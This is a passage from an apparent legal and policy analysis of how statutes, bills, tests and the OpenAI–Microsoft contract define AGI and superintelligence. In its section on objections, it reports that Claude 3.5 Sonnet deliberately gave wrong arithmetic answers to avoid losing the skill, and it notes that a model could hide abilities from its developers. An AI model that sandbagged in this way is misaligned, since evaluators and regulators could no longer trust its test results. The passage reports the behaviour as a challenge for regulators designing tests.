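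The argument against delegation is that a definition can decide which companies may operate, and voters can't remove the officials who write it. Those officials may also have their own interests. The Pentagon buys AI from the companies that its definitions would classify, and in February 2026 it had a dispute with one of them, Anthropic, over contract terms. An agency in that position could set a threshold just low enough to cover the model of a company it disliked. Secrecy makes such abuse harder to detect, and Harrigan's amendment would let the Pentagon keep its tiers of AGI internal. Publishing the tests and the reasons for each threshold would partly address this, although the details of a test for weapons skills could help people who would misuse them.

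A definition that rests only on presidential power is the quickest to write, but it is also the easiest to revoke. The next president revoked Biden's order, including its definition, on his first day in office. By contrast, an agency that wants to repeal a rule made under a statute normally has to repeat the rulemaking procedure and defend its reasons in court, so companies and the public get some warning.

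Legislators could get some of the benefits of both methods by making definitions temporary. For autonomous weapons, Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a detailed law might expire after one or two years, so that Congress would have to revisit it. The drug law in *Touby* instead lets the Attorney General list a drug 30 days after publishing a notice. Under current law, the listing lapses after two years, or three if extended, unless the government completes the full procedure. An AI agency with a similar power could add a newly discovered ability to a list within weeks and justify a permanent entry later.

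The comparison is weaker on evidence, because any competent laboratory can identify a drug by its chemical structure, but evaluators may disagree about whether a model can deceive its supervisors. Drug makers also learned to alter a molecule slightly so that it no longer matched the list. Congress responded in 1986 by extending the law to drugs "substantially similar" to listed ones, and courts have since had to decide which drugs qualify. An agency that listed a dangerous model by name would face the same problem as soon as someone made a slightly altered copy.

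## Scored tests and expert panels

An agency with the power to define AGI would still need a way to tell which machines qualify. It could set a pass mark on a test or ask a panel of experts to decide. No legislature has done either for AGI, but researchers and an international organisation have built tests that might be suitable, and two companies once agreed to let a panel decide.

### Official reports

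The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, comes closest to offering an official test. In June 2025 it released a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI on nine human abilities, each on a five-level scale. Level 1 covers problems that computer scientists solved long ago, and level 5 means AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability.

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing specialists helped build the OECD's scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The OECD used formal tests where they existed, along with competitions and studies of individual systems, and relied on expert judgement for the rest. Tests of vision and language go back decades, but social interaction and creativity lack formal tests, so their ratings depend much more on expert judgement.

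| Ability | Level | What the experts said about the best systems |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Weak at analytical reasoning, and prone to inventing facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | Good social memory, but limited social perception |
| Problem solving | 2 | Superhuman in narrow fields such as logistics, but language models are too brittle |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program, finds surprising strategies |
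| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Poor at evaluating their own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Can generalise, but don't learn as they go |
| Vision | 3 | Can't cope with large changes in lighting or objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms need controlled surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Can't reliably carry out tasks with many steps |

These ratings describe the AI of November 2024 and are now badly out of date. A level 2 for problem solving is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's contribution to a result on prime numbers. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a working paper, has since used the scales to estimate which occupations AI comes closest to matching.

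The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could be "a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence". A law couldn't simply cite the published table, though, because the ratings come from different systems. Creativity gets level 3 because of AlphaZero, while language models typically reach level 2. Nine specialised machines could therefore bring every scale to level 5 without any of them being general. An agency that wanted to know whether Astra was AGI would have to rate Astra itself on all nine scales, and Astra would fall short of level 5 on manipulation because it has no hands. Under this benchmark, a program that could run a bank or design a virus would not count as AGI unless it also had a body that could do physical tasks such as folding laundry.

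The rule for awarding a level is also unsettled. One OECD chapter requires AI to have "most aspects" of the ability described at that level, while the next refers to "all aspects". The OECD used the looser rule when it rated language models 3 for language. It acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, and that it has not yet accounted for systems of several agents. These faults would be serious in a statute, but they matter less in a guide for education and labour ministries, which can learn more from a description such as "can't cope with large changes in lighting" than from a benchmark score. The OECD also drafted a scale for consciousness but left it out of the release, according to its summary of the technical report.

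The International AI Safety Reports cover general-purpose AI, a subject that doesn't require a test for AGI. Governments commissioned them after the Bletchley summit from a group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio. The January 2025 edition mentions AGI mainly to distinguish it from general-purpose AI. It notes that AGI has no universal definition but typically means a potential future AI that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. The 2026 edition groups the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Readers can use its findings on cyberattacks whether they think AGI arrived with Astra or is decades away.

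A 2025 report to the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly is about AGI itself. The council is an association of the Assembly's former presidents and can't bind any government. The report's expert panel, chaired by the futurist Jerome Glenn, described AGI as AI with abilities similar to or greater than people's across a wide range of problems, and stressed that it could act without human oversight. Among other things, the panel proposed an international system for certifying AGI as secure and trustworthy. A certifier would first have to decide which systems are AGI, and the panel's description is no easier to apply than the American ones.

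### Two tests a statute could cite

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sets out the best-known scheme for grading AGI by level rather than as simply present or absent. Above the lowest level, the scheme compares a system with skilled adults, meaning those who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, for example, only adults who are literate and fluent in English count.

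| Level | Standard | Narrow systems placed there |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue and AlphaGo |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

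Morris and colleagues put general systems on the same ladder. They placed ChatGPT at the bottom, as "Emerging AGI", and left every higher level of general AI empty. A legislature could use the ladder to attach light duties to Competent AGI and heavy ones to Virtuoso AGI, instead of picking one moment at which AGI begins. But it would still need a list of tasks. Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that the scheme leaves open which tasks should count and how an evaluator should sample them.

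The OECD criticises the top level as too abstract to measure, which it says requires a system that "outperforms 100% of humans" across all tasks. The DeepMind paper requires this only across a wide range of non-physical tasks, but the criticism still applies because nobody can test every human on even one task.

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes tasks for testing ten abilities, each worth 10 points. Under this definition, a system that scores 100 is AGI.

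| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Long-term memory is divided into storage and retrieval, which are easy to confuse. Storage means learning something new and keeping it, such as the gist of a story or a user's corrections. Retrieval means recalling what is already stored without inventing anything. One sample question asks for Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought there. GPT-5 got all its retrieval points for fluency and none for avoiding inventions. Its speed score was no higher than GPT-4's,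 partly because it processes images and sound slowly.

The pass mark for AGI is higher than the phrase "a well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 represents mastery of everything tested, not just having a degree. Keeping a musical beat is worth one point, so a professor who can't do it would score below 100 and not meet the definition.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks, give examples and let graders use the best tests available at the time, and they accept that different people may arrive at different scores. This flexibility should help their method outlast any fixed set of questions, but it would also let a company and a regulator dispute a score in court. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* uses their scores for GPT-5 but reports a total of 58 instead of 57, which could decide a case if the legal limit were 58.

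Scores for newer models are scarce. In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a paper from November, relied on the scores in the 2025 paper. The argument over Astra shows that the test has little influence even on its own authors. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Gary Marcus, a co-author of the Hendrycks definition, responded to Jensen Huang's announcement by objecting that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", but then turned to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence.

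The hurricane model would not count as AGI under either research proposal. It would be a high-level narrow system on the DeepMind ladder, and it would score close to zero on the ten abilities. A small copy of a large model would be scored on its performance, regardless of its size. The group of 1,200 agents is harder to classify, because an examiner would have to decide whether to test one agent or the whole group together.

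### Two models with the same total

Suppose two models each score 80 on the Hendrycks test, which measures ten abilities. The first gets 8 points for every ability. The second gets 9 points for eight abilities, 8 for another and none for storing long-term memories. Whether a law covers each model depends on how the law uses the ten scores.

| Legal test | Even model | Forgetful model |
|---|---|---|
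| Total of at least 75 | Covered (80) | Covered (80) |
| Total of at least 85 | Not covered (80) | Not covered (80) |
| Total of at least 75, and at least 5 for every ability | Covered | Not covered |
| Total of at least 75, with memory storage counting double | Covered (80) | Not covered (about 73) |
| Coherence score of at least 40 | Covered (80) | Not covered (about 33) |

The coherence score combines the series of averages proposed in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, and it lowers GPT-5's score from 58 to 24. The formula doesn't work if a mark is zero, so the paper replaces zero with one millionth. If it had used one percentage point, the forgetful model would score about 50 and the law in the last row would cover it, so this choice could decide whether a company needs a licence.

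Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points and no memory storage would suffer from "amnesia", and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. That is good advice for researchers, but anyone applying a statute eventually has to decide whether a system meets the definition.

A minimum mark for every ability makes sense for stopping companies from advertising AGI too early, because a machine that forgets each customer overnight is not much like a person. A minimum mark makes much less sense in a safety law. The forgetful model beats the even one at eight of the ten abilities and ties at another, so it might be the better hacker, and an attack that takes an afternoon may not require it to remember anything the next day. *A Definition of AGI* separately defines "cyberwarfare AI" and "pandemic AI" and notes that some dangerous types could arrive before AGI, but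 it does not provide a score for them.

Adding long-term memory could also change the forgetful model's legal status, even if nobody retrained the rest of the model. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that such memory might be an add-on module. If a customer attached one worth 5 points, the total would rise to 85 and the law in the second row would cover the model. Developers already get part of this effect by giving a model a very long text or a database to search. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and don't want evaluators to mistake them for real breadth. Burnell and colleagues would test a system with its built-in tools. An agency would have to choose between those approaches before it could score either model.

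### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

A definition of AGI has probably had its largest legal consequences in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's case against Sam Altman. According to a short news item, *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract used the definition in OpenAI's charter, but with "system" in the singular. Microsoft could have used that wording to argue that a thousand cooperating agents didn't count because no single one of them was AGI. Fletcher and Khan note that Musk also tried to use the idea of AGI, in a 2024 court filing which claimed that GPT-4 and two later versions were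 already a form of it.

A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a profit test. According to documents described by The Information and quoted by Willison, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this test as an addition to the comparison with human workers.

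The reported test was whether the systems had the *ability* to generate the profit, which accounts alone couldn't settle. It required a forecast, and OpenAI was then losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. Profit is also poor evidence of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. The test made more sense as a commercial term, because it kept Microsoft's rights in place until investors could expect their return.

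In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that if OpenAI declared AGI, "an independent expert panel" would verify the declaration. OpenAI published the same terms, and much still depended on the panel's decision.

| Right or payment | When it would end under the October 2025 agreement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's share of revenue to Microsoft | When the panel verified AGI |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights, and the exclusive sale of access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service | At AGI |
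| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | In 2032, with or without AGI |

OpenAI stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, so it was reasonable to bring in outsiders. Fletcher and Khan argue more generally that a contractual threshold changes both companies' incentives even if the technology stays the same, and may reward delay and vagueness. The panel only partly solved the incentive problem, because it could act only after OpenAI declared AGI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before then, the agreement also limited the compute for its models, to a level far above that of the leading systems of the day.

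The Decoder objected that the companies had published no criteria, names or standards for the panel. Two companies can keep these details private if both accept the risk, but a state that used a panel to impose duties on outsiders would have to publish them.

The panel apparently never had a declaration to verify. The companies said in February 2026 that the definition and the process were unchanged, but two months later they announced a new agreement. Microsoft now receives its share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Its licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison infers from the wording that the AGI clause is no longer in force, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* also takes the quoted phrase as an apparent reference to the clause. Greg Brockman said in September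 that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, which fits Willison's inference.

Two parties with expert staff and lawyers ended up preferring a calendar date and a sum of money to a definition of AGI. This isn't enough to conclude that the definition failed, because OpenAI also wanted to sell through other cloud companies, and might have paid to end the exclusive arrangement even if everyone had agreed on what AGI meant.

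### Objections and replies

A fixed pass mark stops working when the test changes. The Decoder reports that when the testing company Artificial Analysis replaced three older tests in its index of AI models, the highest score fell from 73 to 50. A law covering every model that scored above 60 would have applied to the leading model under the old version and to no model under the new one, though no model had become less capable. Keeping the old test doesn't help for long, because eventually every model passes it. Perplexity doesn't have this problem, but it has no pass mark based on human performance.

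Courts have faced a similar problem with IQ scores. Florida barred prisoners facing execution from presenting further evidence of intellectual disability unless they had an IQ score of 70 or below. Freddie Lee Hall had scored 71. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the state had to take account of the test's margin of error, and wrote that intellectual disability "is a condition, not a number". The AGI score has two published results and no published margin of error, far less support than IQ tests have from a century of research and millions of human results. A legislature that used the AGI score would do better to treat a result near the cutoff as a reason to hear more evidence.

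Questions also leak into training data, sometimes on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues write that companies "juice" their results by training on material close to the test, and advise evaluators to rephrase the questions or write new ones. An examiner can guard against this by publishing the syllabus and keeping the questions secret, as licensing boards do for doctors and lawyers. The law would limit that secrecy. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the public must have free access to certain technical standards because they form part of EU law, and a developer facing a ban would demand at least as much access to the test. A court might accept secret questions if the syllabus were public, especially if the developer could see the questions and answers after failing.

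A model may also do worse on purpose. Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, reported in 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately gave wrong answers in arithmetic after reading that a high score would lead to the removal of that skill. Developers also have a reason to want low scores if high ones bring legal duties. Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it, which researchers exposed by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. AI regulators could likewise compare test results with what a model does for paying customers, and could punish developers who train models to fail. Neither measure would reliably catch a model that had learned to hide an ability from its own developer.

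The weights pose a different problem, because no experiment can show that memory should count for as much as mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth and say that other choices could be reasonable. Aguilera Briones credits the approach with a precise human reference group and a long history of test construction, but separates the psychological theory behind the ten abilities, which nobody designed to settle arguments about AI, from later decisions about adapting tests, weighting them and certifying the result. Those decisions need to be disclosed. Arguably they also need a vote, because choosing whether the weights should reflect breadth or danger is a political judgement. A legislature could write the weights into the statute instead of leaving them to whoever designs the exam.

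A panel can adjust to new tests and notice a model that is pretending to be less capable than it is, but its members need lawful authority. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers and miners set binding terms for the rest. Congress would therefore be unwise to give a private panel the final word on which machines are illegal. Government experts need supervision too. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Court held that patent judges appointed by a department head couldn't make final decisions that no superior could review. A workable statute would say who appoints the panel, exclude people with a stake in the companies, set a deadline and require written reasons. It would also let a Senate-confirmed official reverse the panel's decision and a court review it. These are ordinary requirements in administrative law, but the public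 can't see any of these details for the panel in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft.

The best reply to all these objections is that laws constantly rely on outside technical standards. American cities enforce an electrical code written by a private association, and since 1996 Congress has told federal agencies to use standards from such bodies where practical. The EU AI Act presumes that a high-risk system meets the relevant requirements if it follows European standards that the Commission has accepted, although the committees writing them missed their original 2025 deadline. Most American states set the blood-alcohol limit for driving at 0.08 per cent, even though that limit only roughly separates people who can drive tolerably from those who can't.

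These examples show that a law can use an imperfect number, but they give less guidance on what the number should measure. A builder can follow an electrical code's wiring rules without settling the nature of electricity. Decades of crash data support the blood-alcohol limit, but nobody has comparable data linking a score of 80 on ten cognitive abilities to any particular harm. A test of whether a model helps novices through a laboratory procedure is more directly linked to a danger, so the examples support that kind of test better than they support an AGI score.

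Legislators would also have to decide which edition of a test counts. When a US federal agency incorporates a private standard into its rules, it normally adopts one dated edition, and later changes have no legal effect until the agency amends the rule. A law that cited the 2025 version of the Hendrycks test would keep its meaning even as the test became outdated. If the law cited whatever version was current, the test's 33 researchers and their successors could change who needed a licence by revising the test online.

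## Why drafters choose substitutes

Lawmakers who worry about AGI or superintelligence often regulate something else, such as an amount of computing or a list of dangerous abilities. Four explanations are plausible. Experts may disagree too much about AGI for anyone to define it. Binding duties may have to depend on facts that a company can know in advance. Drafters may copy whatever wording already exists. Politicians may prefer terms that provoke less opposition. The need for knowable facts best explains the choice of method, but it doesn't explain S. 5493, which threatens prison, or Section 1535, which Congress enacted without a definition of AGI. Copying explains much of the exact wording.

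### Eight federal texts

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, runs AGORA, a database of more than 1,000 AI laws and policies from the United States and elsewhere. Its overview of the collection gives no count of the documents that mention AGI. A researcher could get one by searching the full texts in the bulk data, which CSET updates monthly, for "artificial general intelligence", "AGI", "superintelligence" and "superintelligent". They would then have to read every match, because AGI means adjusted gross income in American tax law, and a bill can quote a warning about superintelligence without regulating it. They would also need to check each bill's current status. AGORA's copy of the U.S. Senate's S. 2938, for example, dates from February 2026.

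Of eight prominent federal texts that use one of the terms, four are from 2026. This is a small count done by hand and covers only prominent texts, so its proportions may not hold for the rest of AGORA. The four include Senator Blackburn's draft, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, whose full title has the initials TRUMP AMERICA AI, and S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Sanders introduced in March.

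| Text | Term | Defined? | What depends on the term | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUTURE of AI Act, 2017 (both versions) | AGI | Yes | Scope of a committee's advice | Expired |
| S. 2604, 2025 | AGI | Yes | Scope of a Pentagon study | Not enacted |
| S. 2938, 2025 | Superintelligence | Yes | What officials must study | Not enacted |
| Section 1535, 2025 | AGI | No | Mostly examples in a committee's duties | Enacted |
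| S. 4214, March 2026 | Superintelligence | No | Nothing, since it appears only in the findings | Not enacted |
| Blackburn's draft, 2026 | Superintelligence | Yes | What officials must study | Not enacted |
| Harrigan's amendment, June 2026 | AGI | Yes | Pentagon planning | Not enacted |
| S. 5493, September 2026 | Superintelligence | Yes | A permanent ban | Not enacted |

Six of the eight texts define their term, but the only one Congress enacted does not. S. 5493 is the only text that makes a private person's liability depend on the definition.

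### Disagreement among experts

There is good evidence that experts disagree about AGI. *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, reviews nine earlier definitions, including the Turing test and the ability to do economically valuable work, before proposing its own scheme. In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society in the field, reported that AGI had no formal definition and no agreed test. In the panel's survey, 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, but without a shared definition, they may not all have been predicting the same thing.

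Wording matters a great deal even when researchers are given a definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Others estimated when it would be possible to build machines that did every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the equivalent date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two milestones are close in meaning, but the forecasts were 69 years apart. The survey measured forecasts, not preferred definitions, but the gap would give a legislature reason to worry about choosing between these two wordings.

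This disagreement does not fully explain why drafters use substitutes. If it did, they would avoid direct definitions most carefully in the bills with the harshest penalties. S. 5493 has harsh penalties, yet it bases a permanent ban on a comparison with human beings. When Senator Sanders's office announced the proposal, it said that individuals would face prison and companies would face "the corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company.

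Sanders had used a substitute six months earlier. The findings of S. 4214 quote leading researchers' call to prohibit superintelligence, but the bill would halt data centre construction instead. Experts did not settle the meaning of superintelligence in those six months, so their disagreement can't explain why Sanders used a substitute in March and a direct definition in September.

Legislatures can also define a word while specialists are still arguing about it. In the early 1980s, American states began adopting a model law that treats a person as dead once either circulation and breathing or all brain functions have irreversibly stopped. Philosophers have never agreed on what death is, but the law works reasonably well because it requires doctors to apply accepted medical standards, and hospitals already had tests for brain death. An AI law could refer to "accepted scientific standards"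 for AGI in the same way, but no comparable standards exist. Legislators could settle the concept by vote, so the lack of an accepted test is the harder problem for them.

### Duties that begin before a system exists

A company can comply with a duty only if it knows that the duty applies, and some duties have to begin before anyone can test the model. If these constraints explain why drafters choose substitutes, binding duties should rely on measurable substitutes, while direct definitions of AGI and superintelligence should appear in studies and reports.

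S. 2938 is the best evidence of why drafters choose substitutes, because it uses both a definition of superintelligence and a substitute for one. In the U.S. Senate's text, the definition guides what officials study, while the duties and fines depend on a figure of 10^26 operations. The drafters clearly wanted those duties to start early, since they defined a covered developer to include anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" of an advanced system. At that stage, officials could apply only the computing figure. The bill defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which doesn't literally cover a planned system, but a court would probably read the two definitions together so that the early duties had some effect.

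The drafters also expected the number to become outdated. The Energy Secretary's plan for permanent oversight must propose strategies that "account for ongoing improvements in algorithmic efficiency". The drafters apparently accepted a substitute they knew to be imperfect because it could do something the direct definition couldn't.

As introduced in February 2024, California's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also models that people could reasonably expect to perform about as well on common benchmarks. The second clause would have covered efficient models trained with less computing. Failing to cover such models is the main gap in later laws. But the clause would have required a small developer to predict its model's scores, choose the benchmarks and guess how close the scores had to be. Later versions dropped it and added a test of $100 million in computing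 costs. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, presented the cost test as an assurance to start-ups that the bill would not cover them.

The most detailed legal analysis of this problem is *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024), by Charlie Bullock, Suzanne Van Arsdale and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group whose staff also wrote the commentary on the defense act. The paper treats the definition as a tool for a particular regulatory purpose, so there is no single correct definition of a frontier model. A rule that only requires companies to provide information can cover some harmless models without doing much harm, while a licensing rule that covered the same models would do more. The paper examines technical inputs such as computing power, along with measures of capability, what people know about a model, and how people use it. It also considers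 how a legislature can let an agency update the definition as the technology changes.

This analysis makes the choice of a substitute look less like evasion, because a drafter who wants to know who is about to train a very large model does not need to decide what intelligence is. A substitute is less helpful when the law is meant to prevent superintelligence itself, because the drafter then needs some way to connect the two.

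S. 4214 uses a substitute broad enough to cover buildings that aren't used for AI. Buildings on connected sites under common control count as an "artificial intelligence data center" if companies use them to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. They also count if they can draw more than 20 megawatts and either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or use liquid cooling. This second test is easy to check from building plans, but it doesn't mention AI, so a liquid-cooled bitcoin mine drawing 25 megawatts would qualify.

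The power limit is also only loosely related to a model's abilities. If each Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, a 20-megawatt site can run roughly 14,000 of them. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for each chip, the site would reach 10^25 operations in three weeks and 10^26 in about seven months. A developer could therefore train a model above California's threshold at a site within the bill's limit, unless a court decided that the training was "at scale". The hurricane model could run in a building the bill covers, while the small copy of a large model could run on a laptop. The bill makes sense for slowing the whole industry, but not for identifying dangerous systems.

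The need for legal certainty also explains why a building is convenient to regulate. A construction company has to know before it starts building whether the moratorium applies, and it can know the planned power supply. But this explanation doesn't fit S. 5493, which uses a 10^25 threshold for the temporary pause and a direct definition for the permanent ban. It also doesn't fit Section 1535, where Congress left out a definition even though a loose one would have done no harm.

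The EU institutions' *Joint Practical Guide* tells drafters to define ambiguous terms together at the beginning of the act. A drafter who followed this advice would either define AGI or avoid the term. Section 1535 uses the term without defining it, and official drafting manuals don't explain that omission.

### Copied wording

Some phrases appear in one text after another, even when the texts have different purposes.

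| Text | Modification clause | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" | None |
| S. 2938, 2025 | "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit" | "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks" |
| Blackburn's draft, 2026 | Same as S. 2938 | Same as S. 2938 |
| Sanders-Casar summary, September 2026 | "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" | The same phrase, but with "a broad range of" instead of "most" |

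Sanders and Casar's summary is probably based on S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, or on something derived from it, rather than directly on Biden's order. Sanders and Casar write "can easily be modified", as S. 2938 does, where Biden's order has "could be easily modified". Their summary also repeats nine consecutive words from S. 2938's comparison with human beings. In Roll Call's paraphrase, one of the precursor traits in the bill that followed is the capacity to "modify its own functions", which closely resembles the third trait in S. 2938.

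The similarity between Biden's order and S. 2938 is weaker evidence of copying, because the phrase is short and the drafters could have written it independently. But both texts use the unusual verb "exhibits" and share a structure, so copying is still more likely than coincidence.

Blackburn's draft clearly copies from other bills. Its Title VI repeats S. 2938's definition of superintelligence word for word, along with the 10^26 threshold, the definition of a loss-of-control scenario and the fine of at least $1 million a day. Title IX incorporates S. 3952, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Blackburn co-sponsored. The draft and S. 3952 both define a foundation model, with the same grammatical error, as one "trained on broad data at scale and is adaptable to a wide range" of later tasks.

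Copying can also spread a legal flaw. S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill about machines escaping human control, defines AI as pursuing "human-defined objectives", which arguably leaves out a machine that has chosen its own goals. The phrase comes from a definition the OECD adopted in 2019, which Congress put into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 almost unchanged. The OECD removed "human-defined" in November 2023, but the bill still used the older wording almost two years later.

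Blackburn's draft has the same flaw because its general definition of AI refers back to the 2020 act. But Title IX, copied from a different bill, defines an AI system by "a given set of objectives" without requiring humans to define them. A runaway machine could therefore be an AI system under Title IX, but under Title VI it arguably would not be AI and so would not be superintelligence.

The U.S. House's *American Leadership in AI Act* (H.R. 8516, 2026) similarly reuses a definition from a 2022 law on federal agencies' use of AI. The definition excludes a "common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded, such as a word processor". This exception made sense when the AI in a word processor mostly corrected spelling. But a company can now put a leading model in a word processor, and a reader could take the exception to cover the whole product, including the model.

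Drafters have good reasons to reuse words. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Manual on Drafting Style* (1995) advises drafters who have found the right word, "don't be afraid to use it again and again". The EU's guide calls for terminology consistent with acts already in force. In *Lorillard v. Pons* (1978), the Supreme Court presumed that when Congress borrows provisions from an earlier law, it knows how courts have interpreted them. Reusing the modification clause would not carry over a settled meaning, because courts have not given it one.

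Copying explains why the texts have similar wording, but not why drafters choose substitutes over direct definitions. Drafters often keep their source's method, and the figure of 10^26 has spread from Biden's order to several bills and two state laws. But S. 2938's direct definition of superintelligence has spread too. Drafters also decide which parts to copy, and some revise them. Before releasing their bill, Sanders and Casar replaced the borrowed phrase "match or exceed" with a requirement that the system exceed people.

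Senator Blackburn's office decided to leave AGI out of the general definitions in its 2026 draft bill. The office's earlier outline, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, had listed "artificial general intelligence" among the terms the bill would define, without giving the wording. Under that outline, companies "pursuing" AGI would have had to send annual progress reports to a new Federal AI Safety Institute. The 2026 draft's table of contents has no section on those reports.

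This fits the idea that the term AGI was hard to use once staff had to write a binding duty. A company could have avoided the reports by denying that it was pursuing AGI, and an official would have needed to know what AGI was to prove otherwise. But the office also dropped the general definition of a frontier model and the outline's separate section on large frontier developers, so it may simply have been shortening the bill.

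### Votes, lobbying and committees

Politicians rarely explain their choice of definitions, so there is little evidence of their motives. The fear of seeming speculative fits the early documents best, since the National Science and Technology Council said in 2016 that General AI was decades away. By 2025 some senators showed little sign of that fear. S. 2938, which has sponsors from both parties, opens by stating that AI is advancing "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains".

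Naming superintelligence can even be a political advantage, because a bill that names it is a better way to start a public conversation than a bill about 10^25 operations. On the day Sanders and Casar released their bill, about six weeks before the midterm elections, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quoted Sanders as saying that candidates "have got to start talking about it now".

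The bill with the harshest penalties, from Sanders and Casar, also has one of the most direct definitions. The Associated Press reported that the bill faced long odds, so its sponsors may have worried less about whether a court would uphold the definition. But the bill also contains a computing threshold, a new department and an approval process, which it wouldn't need if it were only meant to send a message. Sanders and Casar may have wanted both to change the debate and to draft a workable law.

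Industry pressure is easier to document than embarrassment, but most of the public statements concern how strict a rule should be. CCIA wanted a higher computing threshold in Europe, and David Sacks objected to a lower one in the United States. According to Roll Call, Casar said some people in the industry opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. That objection would apply however the bill defined superintelligence. Companies have an obvious reason to prefer a numerical threshold, because they can plan around it, but that alone doesn't show they persuaded anyone to abandon a direct definition.

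California's governor, Gavin Newsom, evidently found a computing threshold easier to accept as a substitute when fewer duties depended on it. When he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but leaves out some of the heaviest duties, including a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down.

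Committee jurisdiction is a weaker explanation. A bill in Congress goes to the committees responsible for its subject, and each of them can delay it, so drafters have a reason to choose wording that keeps a bill in one committee. H.R. 8516 went to seven House committees, including Agriculture and Ways and Means, even though AGI appears nowhere in its table of contents. This was probably because its subjects include farm research, schools, tax credits and lawsuits over deepfakes. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee received S. 2938, which defines superintelligence, S. 3952, which defines foundation models, and S. 4214, which defines data centres. The choice of definition made no visible difference to where these bills went.

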